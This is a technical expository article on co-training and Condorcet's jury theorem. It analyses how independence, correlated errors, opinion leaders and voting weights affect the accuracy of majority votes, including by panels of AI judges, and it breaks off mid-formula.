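Some variants of co-training give both classifiers the same features but train them with different methods. In 2007, Wang and Zhou, in *Analyzing Co-training Style Algorithms*, tried to explain why this can work. In their set-up, two classifiers learn from l labelled examples, with error rates of at most a0 and b0. The first then labels u new examples, and the second retrains on all l + u. If d is the rate at which the retrained classifier disagrees with the one that taught it, the new limit on its error is

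b1 = b0 − (u/l) · (d − a0),

or zero if this is negative. The limit improves only if the two classifiers disagree more often than the teaching classifier may be wrong.

It is hard to get d clearly above a0. The theorem assumes that the true rule is among the candidate classifiers and that retraining picks the candidate that best fits the pseudolabels. The true rule differs from the pseudolabels only where the first classifier is wrong, and the best-fitting classifier can't differ from them more often than the true rule does. So on the training examples, d should be no higher than about a0. It can be clearly higher only if the two classifiers disagree more on new examples than on the training examples.

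Wang and Zhou's experiments include gains that the theorem doesn't cover. On internet advertisement data, with 28 labelled examples, two classifiers using separate views began with error rates of 11.4% and 10.0% and disagreed on 4.6% of examples. After 25 rounds, their error rates were 7.9% and 6.8%. The starting figures imply that both were wrong on roughly 8% of examples, so they shared most of their errors. The views could still have been independent given the label, because only 14% of the examples were advertisements and both classifiers may have labelled too many examples "not an advertisement".

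A second theorem shows that when pseudolabels greatly outnumber true labels, the retrained classifier becomes almost a copy of the one that supplied the pseudolabels. The two then have nearly the same error rate, and neither can improve the other further. Wang and Zhou suggest that this explains why co-training can make classifiers worse if it runs too long, since combining classifiers that make similar errors reinforces those errors. The spread of wrong labels in Balcan and colleagues' model would produce the same decline, so a fall in accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

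Wang and Zhou ran the most direct test of how differences between learners affect co-training, using only the page words from Blum and Mitchell's course data. They paired a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two classes, with either a small neural network or a naive Bayes classifier. All began with 12 labelled pages, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

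| Partner of the support vector machine | Partner's first error rate | First disagreement | Support vector machine's error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 13.9% | 1.8% | 13.7%, then 12.3% |
| Naive Bayes | 13.3% | 6.9% | 13.7%, then 9.7% |

The partners were about equally accurate at the start, so accuracy is unlikely to explain why naive Bayes helped so much more. Naive Bayes again helped more when there were more labelled pages, but in that case it was also the more accurate partner.

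Disagreement between the classifiers isn't always useful. On tic-tac-toe positions, a support vector machine and a naive Bayes classifier disagreed on about 20% of examples, but both were wrong on 43% and co-training barely changed that. On chess endgames with 100 labelled examples, the classifiers became more alike mainly because the weaker one improved. Its error rate fell from 18.6% to 13.6%, while the stronger one's stayed at about 9.6%.

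### Experiments that changed the views

Theory leaves open how much dependence matters on ordinary data, and several researchers have tested this by changing the views. *Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training* found an advantage for natural and independent splits of the features, but also that an artificial split may be better than none. According to Wang and Zhou (2010), a random split can work when there are many largely redundant features, but would not work in most cases. Muslea (2001) built 60 text classification problems, controlling both the correlation between the views and how often the views implied different labels. An algorithm that asked a person to label the most ambiguous examples outperformed four that relied on unlabelled data alone, without using more labels in total. A person's labels for ambiguous examples can add information that neither view could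 provide to the other.

Wang and Zhou tested their idea about connected paths on the page words of the course data. They divided the words at random in ten ways and chose the division that connected the most unlabelled pages to labelled ones. The undivided words gave a graph with 27 separate pieces, a random division gave 13, and the chosen one gave 9. Co-training with the chosen division had a lower error rate than a single classifier using all the words, for every size of labelled set from 10% to 50% of the pages. It also did better than co-training with a random division, except at a few sizes where the two were about equal. These labelled sets were far larger than the 12 pages Blum and Mitchell used, so the test doesn't show that the method would help when labels are that scarce.

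Du and colleagues made a larger comparison of dependence and co-training results, using 600 random splits of their 30 datasets. Co-training tended to improve accuracy when each view predicted the label well and neither predicted the other's features. But the dataset often mattered more than the split. Co-training improved accuracy with all 20 splits of one set of breast cancer records and hurt it with all 20 splits of the chess endgames. Every feature in the cancer records alone predicted the label with more than 79% accuracy, while most features of the chess positions reached only about 55%.

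They then used all the labels to search for better splits. The search reduced average dependence, measured as the extra accuracy with which one view predicts a feature of the other, from 0.229 to 0.040. The views' average shortfall from perfect accuracy fell only from 0.260 to 0.230. With these splits, co-training improved accuracy on 13 datasets instead of 5 and reduced it on 1 instead of 8. This is good evidence that dependence itself harms co-training, since it was the main thing that changed.

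In practice, a user would have only a few labels to search with. When Du and colleagues searched under this limit, co-training helped on 8 datasets and did harm on 5. Expectation-maximisation, an older method that repeatedly estimates the missing labels and needs no separate views, also helped on 8 and did harm on 5.

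## Condorcet's jury theorem with independent voters

Co-training uses one classifier's answers to train another. Voting counts the sources' answers without changing the sources, so we can calculate exactly how much independence helps. Condorcet calculated this for questions with two options. According to Grofman, Owen and Feld's *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (1983), scholars then forgot his result until Duncan Black rediscovered it in 1958.

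The theorem's two premises are independence and competence, which here means that every voter is right with the same probability p, above one half. Its two conclusions are that the majority's chance of being right rises as an odd-sized group grows, and that it tends to 1. For an odd number n of voters, that chance is

P(n) = Σ C(n, h) · p^h · (1 − p)^(n − h), summed over h from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose which h of the n voters are right. The formula needs independence because it multiplies the voters' separate chances of being right or wrong. With three voters at p = 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784.

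| Each voter's accuracy | 1 voter | 3 voters | 5 voters | 9 voters | 51 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.510 | 0.515 | 0.519 | 0.525 | 0.557 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.733 | 0.926 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.901 | 0.999 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.980 | above 0.999 |

Majority voting improves accuracy a lot when each voter is already fairly accurate, but very little when each barely beats a coin flip. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) points out that an even-sized panel that breaks ties at random is exactly as accurate as a panel with one voter fewer, so adding a tenth voter to a panel of nine doesn't improve its accuracy.

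### Why the majority improves

Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, prove the first conclusion by adding two voters at a time. Two newcomers can change the outcome only if the old majority was ahead by a single vote. Three voters at 0.7 are wrong by one vote in 18.9% of cases, and two newcomers correct them if both are right, which has a 49% chance. The three are right by one vote in 44.1% of cases, and the newcomers overturn them only if both are wrong, which has a 9% chance. The panel therefore gains 9.3 percentage points and loses 4.0, which takes it from 78.4% to 83.7%. In general, for n = 2m + 1,

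P(n + 2) − P(n) = C(n, m) · [p(1 − p)]^(m + 1) · (2p − 1).

Adding two voters makes the majority more likely to be correct when p, each voter's probability of being right, is above one half, and less likely when p is below one half. Nine independent voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 27% of the time.

The second conclusion follows from the law of large numbers. The share of voters who are right has an average of p. Since the errors are independent, the variance of that share is p(1 − p)/n, which shrinks towards zero as voters join. The majority can be wrong only if the share falls at least p − ½ below its average. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any quantity strays far from its average, then gives

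P(majority wrong) ≤ p(1 − p) / [n · (p − ½)²].

At p = 0.7, the upper bound on the error rate is 5.25/n, which goes to zero as n grows, but the true error rate falls much faster. Sasahara and colleagues use a tighter bound, [4p(1 − p)]^(n/2), which at p = 0.7 drops by 16% with every two voters added.

Repeated sampling from one language model satisfies the independence premise exactly, provided that the question, prompt and settings stay the same and each run is separate. But p is then the model's chance of answering that question correctly. If p is 40%, taking more samples makes a wrong majority more likely. Sasahara and colleagues note that this problem can't be detected from the split in the votes, because a model that is right 40% of the time produces the same pattern of splits as one that is right 60% of the time.

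### Competence under each possible truth

Modern versions of the theorem usually assume that voters' errors are independent given the truth, and that each voter is more often right than wrong whatever the truth is. For example, a juror must be right more than half the time when the defendant is guilty, and also when the defendant is innocent. Both of Condorcet's conclusions still follow. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this competence premise is stronger than the original, which concerns only the average over guilty and innocent defendants.

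If voters lean towards one answer, adding more of them can make the majority less accurate, even when each voter is right more than half the time. Suppose that half of the outputs a panel checks are sound, and that each judge approves 95% of the sound ones but rejects only 45% of the flawed ones. Each judge is then right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent given the truth, a majority of three is right 70.9% of the time, but a majority of nine is right only 68.9% of the time. As more judges join, the panel approves nearly everything, and its accuracy falls towards 50%.

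The votes are still informative, because each judge approves sound outputs much more often than flawed ones. (The "handouts" rule in Blum and Mitchell's proof was useful for the same reason.) The problem is the number of votes required for approval. If the nine judges approve an output only when at least eight of them vote for it, they are right on 93% of sound outputs and 96% of flawed ones. Choosing that threshold requires knowing how the judges lean, which their average accuracy alone doesn't show.

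### What a unanimous vote would mean

Let nine independent voters each be right 70% of the time, whichever answer is true. They are all right with probability 0.7⁹, or about 4.0%, and all wrong with probability 0.3⁹, or about 0.002%. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, a unanimous panel of k voters is right with probability

1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k].

If nine independent voters are each right with probability 0.7, a unanimous verdict is correct with probability 99.95%, so it is wrong about once in 2,000 cases. This figure depends on independence, which allows the nine chances of error to be multiplied. Nine voters who always erred together would be unanimous every time and wrong in 30% of cases.

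Close votes are much weaker evidence. The odds that the majority is right are (p/(1 − p)) raised to the power of its lead, which is the number of votes for the majority's answer minus the number against. For a given lead, the size of the panel doesn't matter. With p = 0.7, a 5–4 vote gives odds of 7 to 3, so the majority is right 70% of the time, as often as a single voter. The panel's overall accuracy of 90% is an average over such narrow wins and more lopsided ones.

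These odds also hold only if both answers were equally likely before the vote. Suppose only one output in 100 is flawed and all nine judges call an output flawed. The odds that they are right are then about 2,050 × 1/99, or 21 to 1, so they are wrong in about one in 22 such cases.

Independent voters should often disagree. The nine voters who are each right 70% of the time are unanimous in only 4% of cases. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that even among 20 voters who are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent in about 61% of cases, although the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. Someone who took disagreement as a sign that a panel was unreliable would distrust many of its correct answers.

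### The best weights for unequal voters

When voters differ in accuracy, counting their votes equally wastes information. The best weights follow from comparing how likely a pattern of votes is under each answer. Let voter i be right with probability pi, whichever answer is true. If the truth is "yes", everyone who voted "yes" is right and everyone who voted "no" is wrong. Under independence, the probability of the pattern is therefore the product of pi over the "yes" voters times the product of 1 − pi over the "no" voters. If the truth is "no", pi and 1 − pi change places. Dividing the first probability by the second and taking logarithms gives

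(sum of wi over "yes" voters) − (sum of wi over "no" voters), where wi = log(pi / (1 − pi)).

If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, "yes" is more probable whenever this difference is positive. No other rule that uses only the votes can have a lower error rate, because this one picks the more probable answer for every pattern of votes. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) extends the rule to cases where one answer is more likely at the start or one kind of error is worse. Each of these adds a constant to the sum. If missing a flaw is ten times as bad as a false alarm, for example, the constant is log 10 = 2.3 in favour of "flawed", which equals nearly three votes from judges who are right 70% of the time.

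In natural logarithms, a voter with accuracy 0.5 gets a weight of 0, one at 0.6 gets 0.41, one at 0.7 gets 0.85 and one at 0.9 gets 2.20, so it takes six voters at 0.6 to outvote one at 0.9. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the example of a group with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Either of the two best members alone is right 90% of the time, an unweighted majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, and the weighted majority 92.7%. Under this weighting, the two best members decide if they agree, and the other three break the tie if they don't.

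A voter's weight depends only on that voter's own accuracy, so it stays the same in any panel. This holds only if the voters are independent. If two voters are near-copies, the second vote should add almost nothing to the first.

Calculating the weights also requires each voter's accuracy, which in practice has to be estimated from a sample of questions. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) does this for language models, using questions with known answers. Small samples are risky because a voter who gets all of five test questions right has an estimated accuracy of 100% and so an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, show that when accuracies have to be estimated, no single rule is best for every possible set of true accuracies. For small samples they analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one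 half.

### When extra voters make the majority worse

A panel that gives every vote the same weight can lose accuracy when it adds weaker voters, even if every voter is independent and better than chance. Suppose a judge who is right 90% of the time is joined by two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right only 79.2% of the time, because the two colleagues can outvote the better judge. With four such colleagues, the figure is 78.6%. Accuracy then rises, but the panel needs 32 of them to be more accurate than the first judge alone. A weighted vote would never fall below 90%, since the colleagues could not change the result until there were six of them. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes the same initial decline as much less competent voters join.

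Whether a panel should add a voter therefore depends on who is already in it. Feld and Grofman (1984), in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, found that even a newcomer who is better than the average member can make the majority less accurate. If two members are always right and a third guesses, the majority is always right. Adding a fourth member who is right 90% of the time lowers its accuracy to 97.5%, because the guesser and the newcomer will sometimes both be wrong and produce a tie. Feld and Grofman also proved that if nobody in the group is worse than chance, the majority is always at least as accurate as the average member, and a newcomer who is more accurate than the existing majority always improves it.

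Neither result implies that the majority will beat the best member. For three voters, *Are two better than one* states the condition that any two of the optimal weights must add up to more than the third. Shapley and Grofman's example of voters at 0.55, 0.6 and 0.7 fails this condition, and their majority is right 67.3% of the time, compared with 70% for the best voter. Raising the weakest voter from 0.55 to 0.65 satisfies the condition and raises the majority's accuracy to 71.9%.

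In very large groups, these differences between voters matter less. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989) proved that the probability of an unweighted majority being correct still approaches 1 as the group grows, provided the voters' average accuracy stays above 50% by some fixed margin. If each new voter is closer to guessing than the last, the majority's accuracy can fall towards 50%.

### More than two options

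When there are more than two options, one can get the most votes without getting a majority. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) proved that the probability of this plurality winner being right approaches 1 as the number of independent voters grows, provided that each voter is more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one. A large group can therefore be likely to choose correctly even if each voter is usually wrong. For example, if each voter chooses the right option with probability 0.40 and two wrong options with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, the right option wins without a tie 41% of the time with 11 voters, 69% with 101 and 96.5% with 1,001.

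The outcome depends on the right answer's lead over the most popular wrong answer. If each voter chose the right option with probability 0.40 and one of the wrong options with probability 0.45, then by the same theorem the probability that the wrong option wins would approach 1 as the number of voters grew. A judge's accuracy on multiple-choice questions is therefore not enough to predict how a panel will do, because it doesn't measure whether the errors are scattered or concentrated on one answer.

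Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best weights for language models that choose among K options. They shuffle the labels of the options for every question, so that a wrong answer is equally likely to carry any of the wrong labels, and assume that the models' answers are independent given the right one. A model with accuracy x then gets the weight

log[(K − 1) · x / (1 − x)],

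which reduces to the earlier formula when K is 2. With four options, a model that is right half the time gets a weight of 1.10, although it would get none on a yes-or-no question. With these weights, the panel is more accurate than its best model unless that model's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined.

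## Majority voting when voters share causes of error

In a large group of independent voters, the majority is reliable because the variance of the share who are right, p(1 − p)/n, shrinks to zero. If a shared cause affects all the voters' judgments, part of that variance remains however many voters there are.

Suppose a panel of nine judges faces two kinds of item. On 80% of items, each judge is right with probability 0.85. The other 20% contain a trap, and on these each judge is right with probability only 0.20. Within each kind of item, the judges' errors are independent, and traps are equally common whichever answer is true. Overall, each judge is right 72% of the time.

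Nine independent judges with that accuracy would reach a correct majority on 92% of items. These nine do so on 99.4% of the ordinary items but only 2.0% of the traps, or 80% of all items. Adding more judges could hardly raise that figure, because the majority already gets nearly every ordinary item right and nearly every trap wrong.

### What a very large group converges to

Let S be everything the voters have in common when they face an item, such as the evidence they all see or a shared tendency to make a particular mistake. Let p(S) be their item-specific accuracy, the chance that a voter is right on that kind of item. Assume that p(S) is the same for every voter and that their errors are independent given the truth and S.

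By the law of large numbers, the share of voters who are right about an item then approaches p(S) as the group grows. The majority will be right if p(S) is above one half and wrong if it is below. If p(S) is exactly one half, the majority is right half the time. Averaging over all items gives

P(majority right) → P(p(S) > ½) + ½ · P(p(S) = ½).

The limit depends on how often item-specific accuracy exceeds one half, and by how much makes no difference. The same set-up shows which part of the variance survives:

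Var(share right) = Var(p(S)) + E[p(S)(1 − p(S))]/n.

Only the second term shrinks as the number of voters grows. The first term also determines the error correlation between any two voters, phi = Var(p(S)) / (p(1 − p)), where p is their average accuracy. For the panel above, the variance of p(S) is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.65² = 0.0676, so phi is 0.0676 / (0.72 × 0.28) = 0.335.

*Odds Law* (2026) presents the result as a lower bound on the error of majority voting and explains why the set-up is more general than it looks. Voters are exchangeable if the probability of a pattern of right and wrong votes depends only on how many votes are right, not on who cast them. By de Finetti's theorem, any infinite group of exchangeable voters behaves as though its members were independent given some hidden variable S. The economist Krishna Ladha based a jury theorem on this fact in 1993.

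### Evidence that misleads the whole jury

Dietrich and List (2004) applied this reasoning to courtrooms in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Jurors all hear the same witnesses, and most legal systems require them to ignore anything they learned elsewhere. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, it can mislead all of them. Their votes are therefore dependent given the truth. Someone who knows that the defendant is guilty, and sees ten jurors vote "not guilty", will infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh to vote the same way. Condorcet's theorem might fit a jury whose members had each inspected the crime scene separately and found a new piece of evidence.

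In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence. A juror is competent if, whatever the evidence, she is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. The ideal observer has only the evidence to go on, so misleading evidence misleads him too. As the jury grows, the jurors' individual mistakes in reading the evidence average out, and the probability that the majority agrees with the ideal observer approaches 1. The majority's chance of being right therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

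Even a unanimous vote can prove only so much. Let r be the probability of guilt before the trial, e1 the probability that the evidence points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and e0 the probability that it points to innocence if the defendant is innocent. If all bodies of evidence are equally easy to interpret, the probability of guilt after a unanimous "guilty" vote approaches

1 / [1 + ((1 − r)/r) · ((1 − e0)/e1)]

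as the jury grows. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand and the evidence points the right way 90% of the time in either case, this limit is 90%. A court that required 95% certainty could then never convict on the strength of the votes, even with ten million jurors. Nine jurors who each interpret the evidence correctly 70% of the time already bring the figure to 89.96%, compared with 99.95% for nine independent jurors who are each right 70% of the time.

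Voters who gather their own evidence may escape this limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run a separate test on the same patient, and says this may be the only kind of case in which a huge group could be infallible. Even then, it says, it is implausible that the tests would share no source of error. AI judges that all read the same output and consult nothing else are in the same position as an ordinary jury.

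### Independence or competence

A jury theorem of the classical kind needs voters to be independent and competent given the same facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma about which facts those should be. Independence is plausible only if they include nearly every common cause, while competence is plausible only if they include very little. The panel of nine judges illustrates both sides:

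| What is held fixed | Are errors independent? | Is each judge right more than half the time? |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer | No, phi is 0.335 | Yes, 72% |
| The true answer and the kind of item | Yes | Not on traps, where it is 20% |

This conflict is not logically necessary. If the judges were right 55% of the time even on traps, they would satisfy both premises in the second row, and a large enough panel would almost never be wrong. But holding more facts fixed divides the items into narrower classes, and some of these will almost inevitably consist of items that most voters get wrong. The Encyclopedia's example is trials in which the witnesses seem honest but are lying.

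Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, responded by holding all the common causes fixed and weakening the competence premise. They assume only that item-specific accuracy "tends to exceed" one half, which means that an accuracy of ½ + x is at least as common as one of ½ − x, for every positive x. They prove that larger groups are then at least as accurate as smaller ones, but that group accuracy approaches a limit below 1 unless voters are never worse than chance. For example, if each economic adviser is more likely to be right than wrong on 80% of forecasting problems and more likely to be wrong than right on the other 20%, the majority's accuracy approaches 80% as the group grows.

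They find this much more believable than the classical conclusion. Under Condorcet's premises, if 100,000 voters were each right 51% of the time, the majority would be wrong in only about one of every eight billion decisions.

The new competence premise is still demanding. The panel of nine judges fails it, because the judges' accuracy is 0.20 on a fifth of the items and 0.80 on none. The effect here is negligible, since the majority's accuracy peaks at 80.04% with 13 judges and then falls back towards 80%. In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a simpler theorem for voters who are right with probability p on every easy problem and 1 − p on every hard one. Larger groups are then more accurate if easy problems outnumber hard ones, and less accurate if the reverse is true. They warn that this no longer follows if the two accuracies lie at different distances from one half.

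### The same accuracy and correlation, different majorities

A second panel shows how much those distances matter. Its judges are each right with probability 0.98 on half of the items and 0.46 on the other half, so their average accuracy is again 0.72. The variance of item-specific accuracy is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.52² = 0.0676, as before, so phi is again 0.335. The table compares this 98/46 panel with the earlier 85/20 panel and with independent judges.

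| Probability that the majority is right | 1 judge | 3 judges | 9 judges | 51 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.92 | above 0.999 | 1 |
| 85/20 panel | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 98/46 panel | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

On the harder half of the items, each judge on the 98/46 panel is right 46% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. Adding judges lowers the majority's accuracy on those items, to 40% with nine judges and 28% with 51. Dietrich and Spiekermann make the same point with accuracies of 0.99 and 0.49. In their example, one economist is right 74% of the time, but the majority of a huge group is right only half the time.

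The effective number of votes is also the same for both panels, at 9/(1 + 8 × 0.335), or about 2.4. *Odds Law* derives this formula as the number of independent voters that would give the same variance in the share of right votes, and shows that it can never exceed 1/phi, here about 3. But panels with the same variance need not be equally accurate. An effective number of 2.4 suggests an accuracy between that of one independent judge (0.72) and three (0.81). The 85/20 panel falls in that range, but the 98/46 panel is less accurate than a single judge.

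Unanimous verdicts are more reliable on the 98/46 panel than on the 85/20 panel. Nine judges on the 85/20 panel agree unanimously on 21% of items and are wrong in 12.7% of those cases, whereas nine independent judges with an accuracy of 0.72 would be wrong in only about one unanimous verdict in 4,900. On the 98/46 panel, nine judges are unanimous on 42% of items and wrong in 0.5% of those cases. Judges tend to agree on the wrong answer when an item is a trap, but they split when it is close to a coin toss. Someone who accepted every majority verdict should still prefer the 85/20 panel, while someone who acted only on unanimous verdicts should prefer the 98/46 panel. The two panels have the same average accuracy and phi, so these measures can't be used to choose between them.

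Much more extreme cases are possible with the same average accuracy and correlation. Suppose that all the judges are right on 45.2% of items, all are wrong on 1.2%, and their accuracy on the remaining 53.6% is very close to one half. Average accuracy is then about 0.72 and phi about 0.335. The majority in a very large panel is right on 98.8% of all items if accuracy on the remaining items is just above one half, but on only 45.2% if it is just below. These are the upper and lower limits for exchangeable judges with this average accuracy and correlation. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* describes earlier work that calculates such best and worst cases in general.

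Slightly improving accuracy on the right items can therefore help more than adding any number of voters. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, raising accuracy on difficult problems from 0.49 to 0.51 would raise each economist's average accuracy by only one percentage point, but would raise the majority's accuracy in the limit of a large group from 50% to 100%. They conclude that education and discussion before a vote may be crucial to how well a group decides. Under the classical theorem, both seem unnecessary because a large enough group would be right anyway.

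### Voters who copy a leader

One common cause is a person or source that many voters follow. In 1989, Boland, Proschan and Tong proposed a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise decides independently. The leader doesn't vote, and is right with the same probability p as everyone else. A voter's accuracy is then

p + π(1 − p) when the leader is right,

p(1 − π) when the leader is wrong.

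Here S is the leader's opinion. When the leader is right, voters do better than usual, so the majority in a large group will be right too. When the leader is wrong, the majority can still be right if p(1 − π) is above one half, that is, if π is below 1 − 1/(2p). Below this threshold, the majority's accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows, as it would without a leader. Above it, the majority in a very large group is right exactly when the leader is.

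For voters who are right 70% of the time, the threshold is 0.286. If they copy the leader a quarter of the time, their accuracy when the leader is wrong is 52.5%, and a large enough group will overrule the leader. If they copy the leader a third of the time, that accuracy falls to 46.7%, and a large group will repeat the leader's mistakes.

*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) expresses this model in terms of correlation. If the leader and the voters are equally accurate, the correlation between any two voters is π², so the threshold of 0.286 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.08. More generally, if the leader's accuracy is q, the covariance between any two voters is π²q(1 − q), regardless of the voters' own accuracy.

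Karge's paper also gives a guarantee for more than two options. A large group is assured of success if π is below Δ/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the margin by which voters, when deciding for themselves, are on average more likely to choose the right option than any wrong one. With two options, Δ is 2p − 1, which gives the same threshold as before. The guarantee can be weak for finite groups. With 100 voters, five options, Δ = 0.3, π = 0.1 and a leader who is right half the time, the guaranteed chance of success is only 48%.

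A threshold of this kind for the correlation is valid only if an opinion leader causes the correlation. Voters with an accuracy of 0.72 who copy an equally accurate leader 58% of the time have a phi of 0.335, the same as in the 85/20 and 98/46 panels. Nine of them produce a correct majority 75% of the time, and as the panel grows this falls to a limit of 72%, the leader's own accuracy. All three panels have the same voter accuracy and correlation, but their limits are 80% for the 85/20 panel, 50% for the 98/46 panel and 72% for the panel with a leader.

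Under certain conditions, opinion leaders can also make a small group more accurate, as the philosopher David Estlund showed in 1994, according to Pivato's *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (2017). For example, nine independent voters who are each right 55% of the time have a correct majority 62% of the time. If each voter instead copies, half the time, a leader who is right 90% of the time, the figure rises to 88%. Copying makes the votes more correlated, but it also gives the group access to better judgement. However, it limits the accuracy of a larger group to 90%.

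### Dependence that no pair of voters reveals

Three voters are enough to show why pairwise correlations leave so much open. If any two of them are equally likely to be right together, then

P(majority right) = 3 · P(two given voters are both right) − 2 · P(all three are right).

The voters' accuracy and phi determine the first term but not the second. The table shows three ways that three voters could each be right 70% of the time with zero correlation between every pair.

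| | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 34.3% | 44.1% | 18.9% | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| Highest possible accuracy | 28% | 63% | 0% | 9% | 91% |
| Lowest possible accuracy | 37% | 36% | 27% | 0% | 73% |

In every row 30% of the votes are wrong, but the rows differ in how those wrong votes are distributed over the items. One wrong vote on an item doesn't change the majority verdict, two make it wrong, and a third does no further harm. Wrong votes therefore reduce the majority's accuracy most when they fall two to an item. The most accurate group again has the least reliable unanimous verdicts, with 9 in 37 of them wrong. The least accurate group is never unanimously wrong.

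Serguei Kaniovski studied this problem for groups of any size in papers of 2009 and 2010. He used the statistician Bahadur's representation, which multiplies the probability that a pattern of votes would have under independence by a correction. The correction has a term for every pair of voters, every trio, and so on up to the whole group. As Karge summarises the result, dependence may improve or worsen a group's accuracy, depending on the voters' competence and the structure of the correlation. Pivato reports that Kaniovski and Zaigraev later found that, in one special case, a suitable quota (the number of votes needed for a decision) cancels out the effect of the correlations.

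For nine judges, the complete correction contains 36 terms for pairs of judges and 466 for larger sets. A modest test set is too small to estimate them all. In practice, a user must either assume a particular common cause or count how often the panel's majority is wrong on items with known answers.

### Correlations that fade as the group grows

Pairwise correlation does provide a guarantee when it is low enough. If the voters have an accuracy of p and an average phi of r across all pairs, Chebyshev's inequality gives

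P(majority wrong) ≤ p(1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)r] / [n · (p − ½)²].

With p at 0.72 and r at 0.02, this bound limits the error of a very large group to 8.3%, whatever causes the correlation. With r at 0.335, the bound exceeds 100%, so it places no limit on the error. If r falls to zero as the group grows, so does the bound, and the majority's accuracy approaches 1.

Ladha proved a result of this kind in 1992, with a condition on the average correlation instead of on each pair. He also gave conditions under which a majority of correlated voters beats the average voter. Negative correlation between groups, he showed, can help even if some voters are poorly informed, because errors partly cancel when one school of thought tends to be right where another is wrong.

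In the 1990s Ladha and Sven Berg compared two simple models of how votes might depend on each other, one with negative correlation and one with positive. In both, each voter draws a ball marked "right" or "wrong" from an urn. In the first, voters do not put the balls back, so each wrong vote makes the next one less likely to be wrong. Pivato reports that Condorcet's conclusion about very large groups still holds in this case. In the second, a Pólya urn, each voter returns the ball and adds another with the same mark, so a wrong vote makes further wrong votes more likely.

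If votes are drawn from a Pólya urn that starts with two "right" balls and one "wrong" one, each voter is right two-thirds of the time, and any two votes have a correlation (phi) of 0.25. The majority is right 70% of the time with three voters and 73% with nine, and its accuracy approaches 75% as more voters are added. The group is more accurate than its individual members, as Berg and Ladha found, but chance in the early draws can permanently decide the outcome.

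Pivato's theorem covers many voting rules, including plurality voting and taking the average or median of numerical estimates. A suitable rule is almost certain to be right in a large group if the average vote would point to the right answer and the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. Some voters may still be strongly correlated with each other. For example, if 1,000 voters belong to 100 groups of ten and each group always votes alike, only 0.9% of pairs share a group. With 10,000 voters in groups of ten, only 0.09% do. Pivato shows that social networks satisfy the covariance condition if they are not too richly connected, and that discussion before a vote preserves it if no individual is too influential.

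The condition fails when one cause affects every voter, or when the number of groups stays fixed while the groups grow. If every new judge came from one of five equally large model families, and members of a family made the same mistakes, about a fifth of all pairs would remain correlated however large the panel grew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to the conclusion that very large sets of voters are infallible, even in theorems that allow some dependence, such as Pivato's. Pivato has shown a condition under which that conclusion holds, but voters who share evidence will seldom meet it.

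A recent model of AI panels has no safe level of correlation at all. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) gives each agent a hidden score that combines a common factor, W, with noise of its own. If both have bell-shaped distributions and ρ is the correlation between two agents' scores, the accuracy of a very large majority approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

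where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. For agents who are right 80% of the time, the majority's error is 0.4% if ρ is 0.1 and 12% if ρ is 0.5. It never reaches zero for a positive ρ, because W will occasionally be bad enough to push most agents into error. (The hidden correlation ρ is higher than phi for the same pair of agents.) With the correlations that the researchers measured between open-weight models from different families, an unlimited panel would keep between 21% and 90% of a single agent's error. That range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of pairs, so the benefit of voting depends greatly on which models are on the panel.

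### Voters who may abstain

The majority might be right more often if weak voters abstained. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, analysed a system in which each voter answers a series of practice questions and uses the feedback to update an estimate of its own accuracy. It votes on the final question only if it is sufficiently confident that its accuracy is above one half. A voter that begins with no opinion about its accuracy and gets three practice answers right and two wrong is about 66% confident that its accuracy is above one half. It would vote if the required confidence were 50% but abstain if it were 75%.

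With N voters and T rounds, of which the last is the real vote, the majority is right with probability at least

1 − exp( −[Σ (2pᵢ − 1)dᵢ]² / (2 Σ [(T − 1)(2pᵢ − 1)² + 4]) ),
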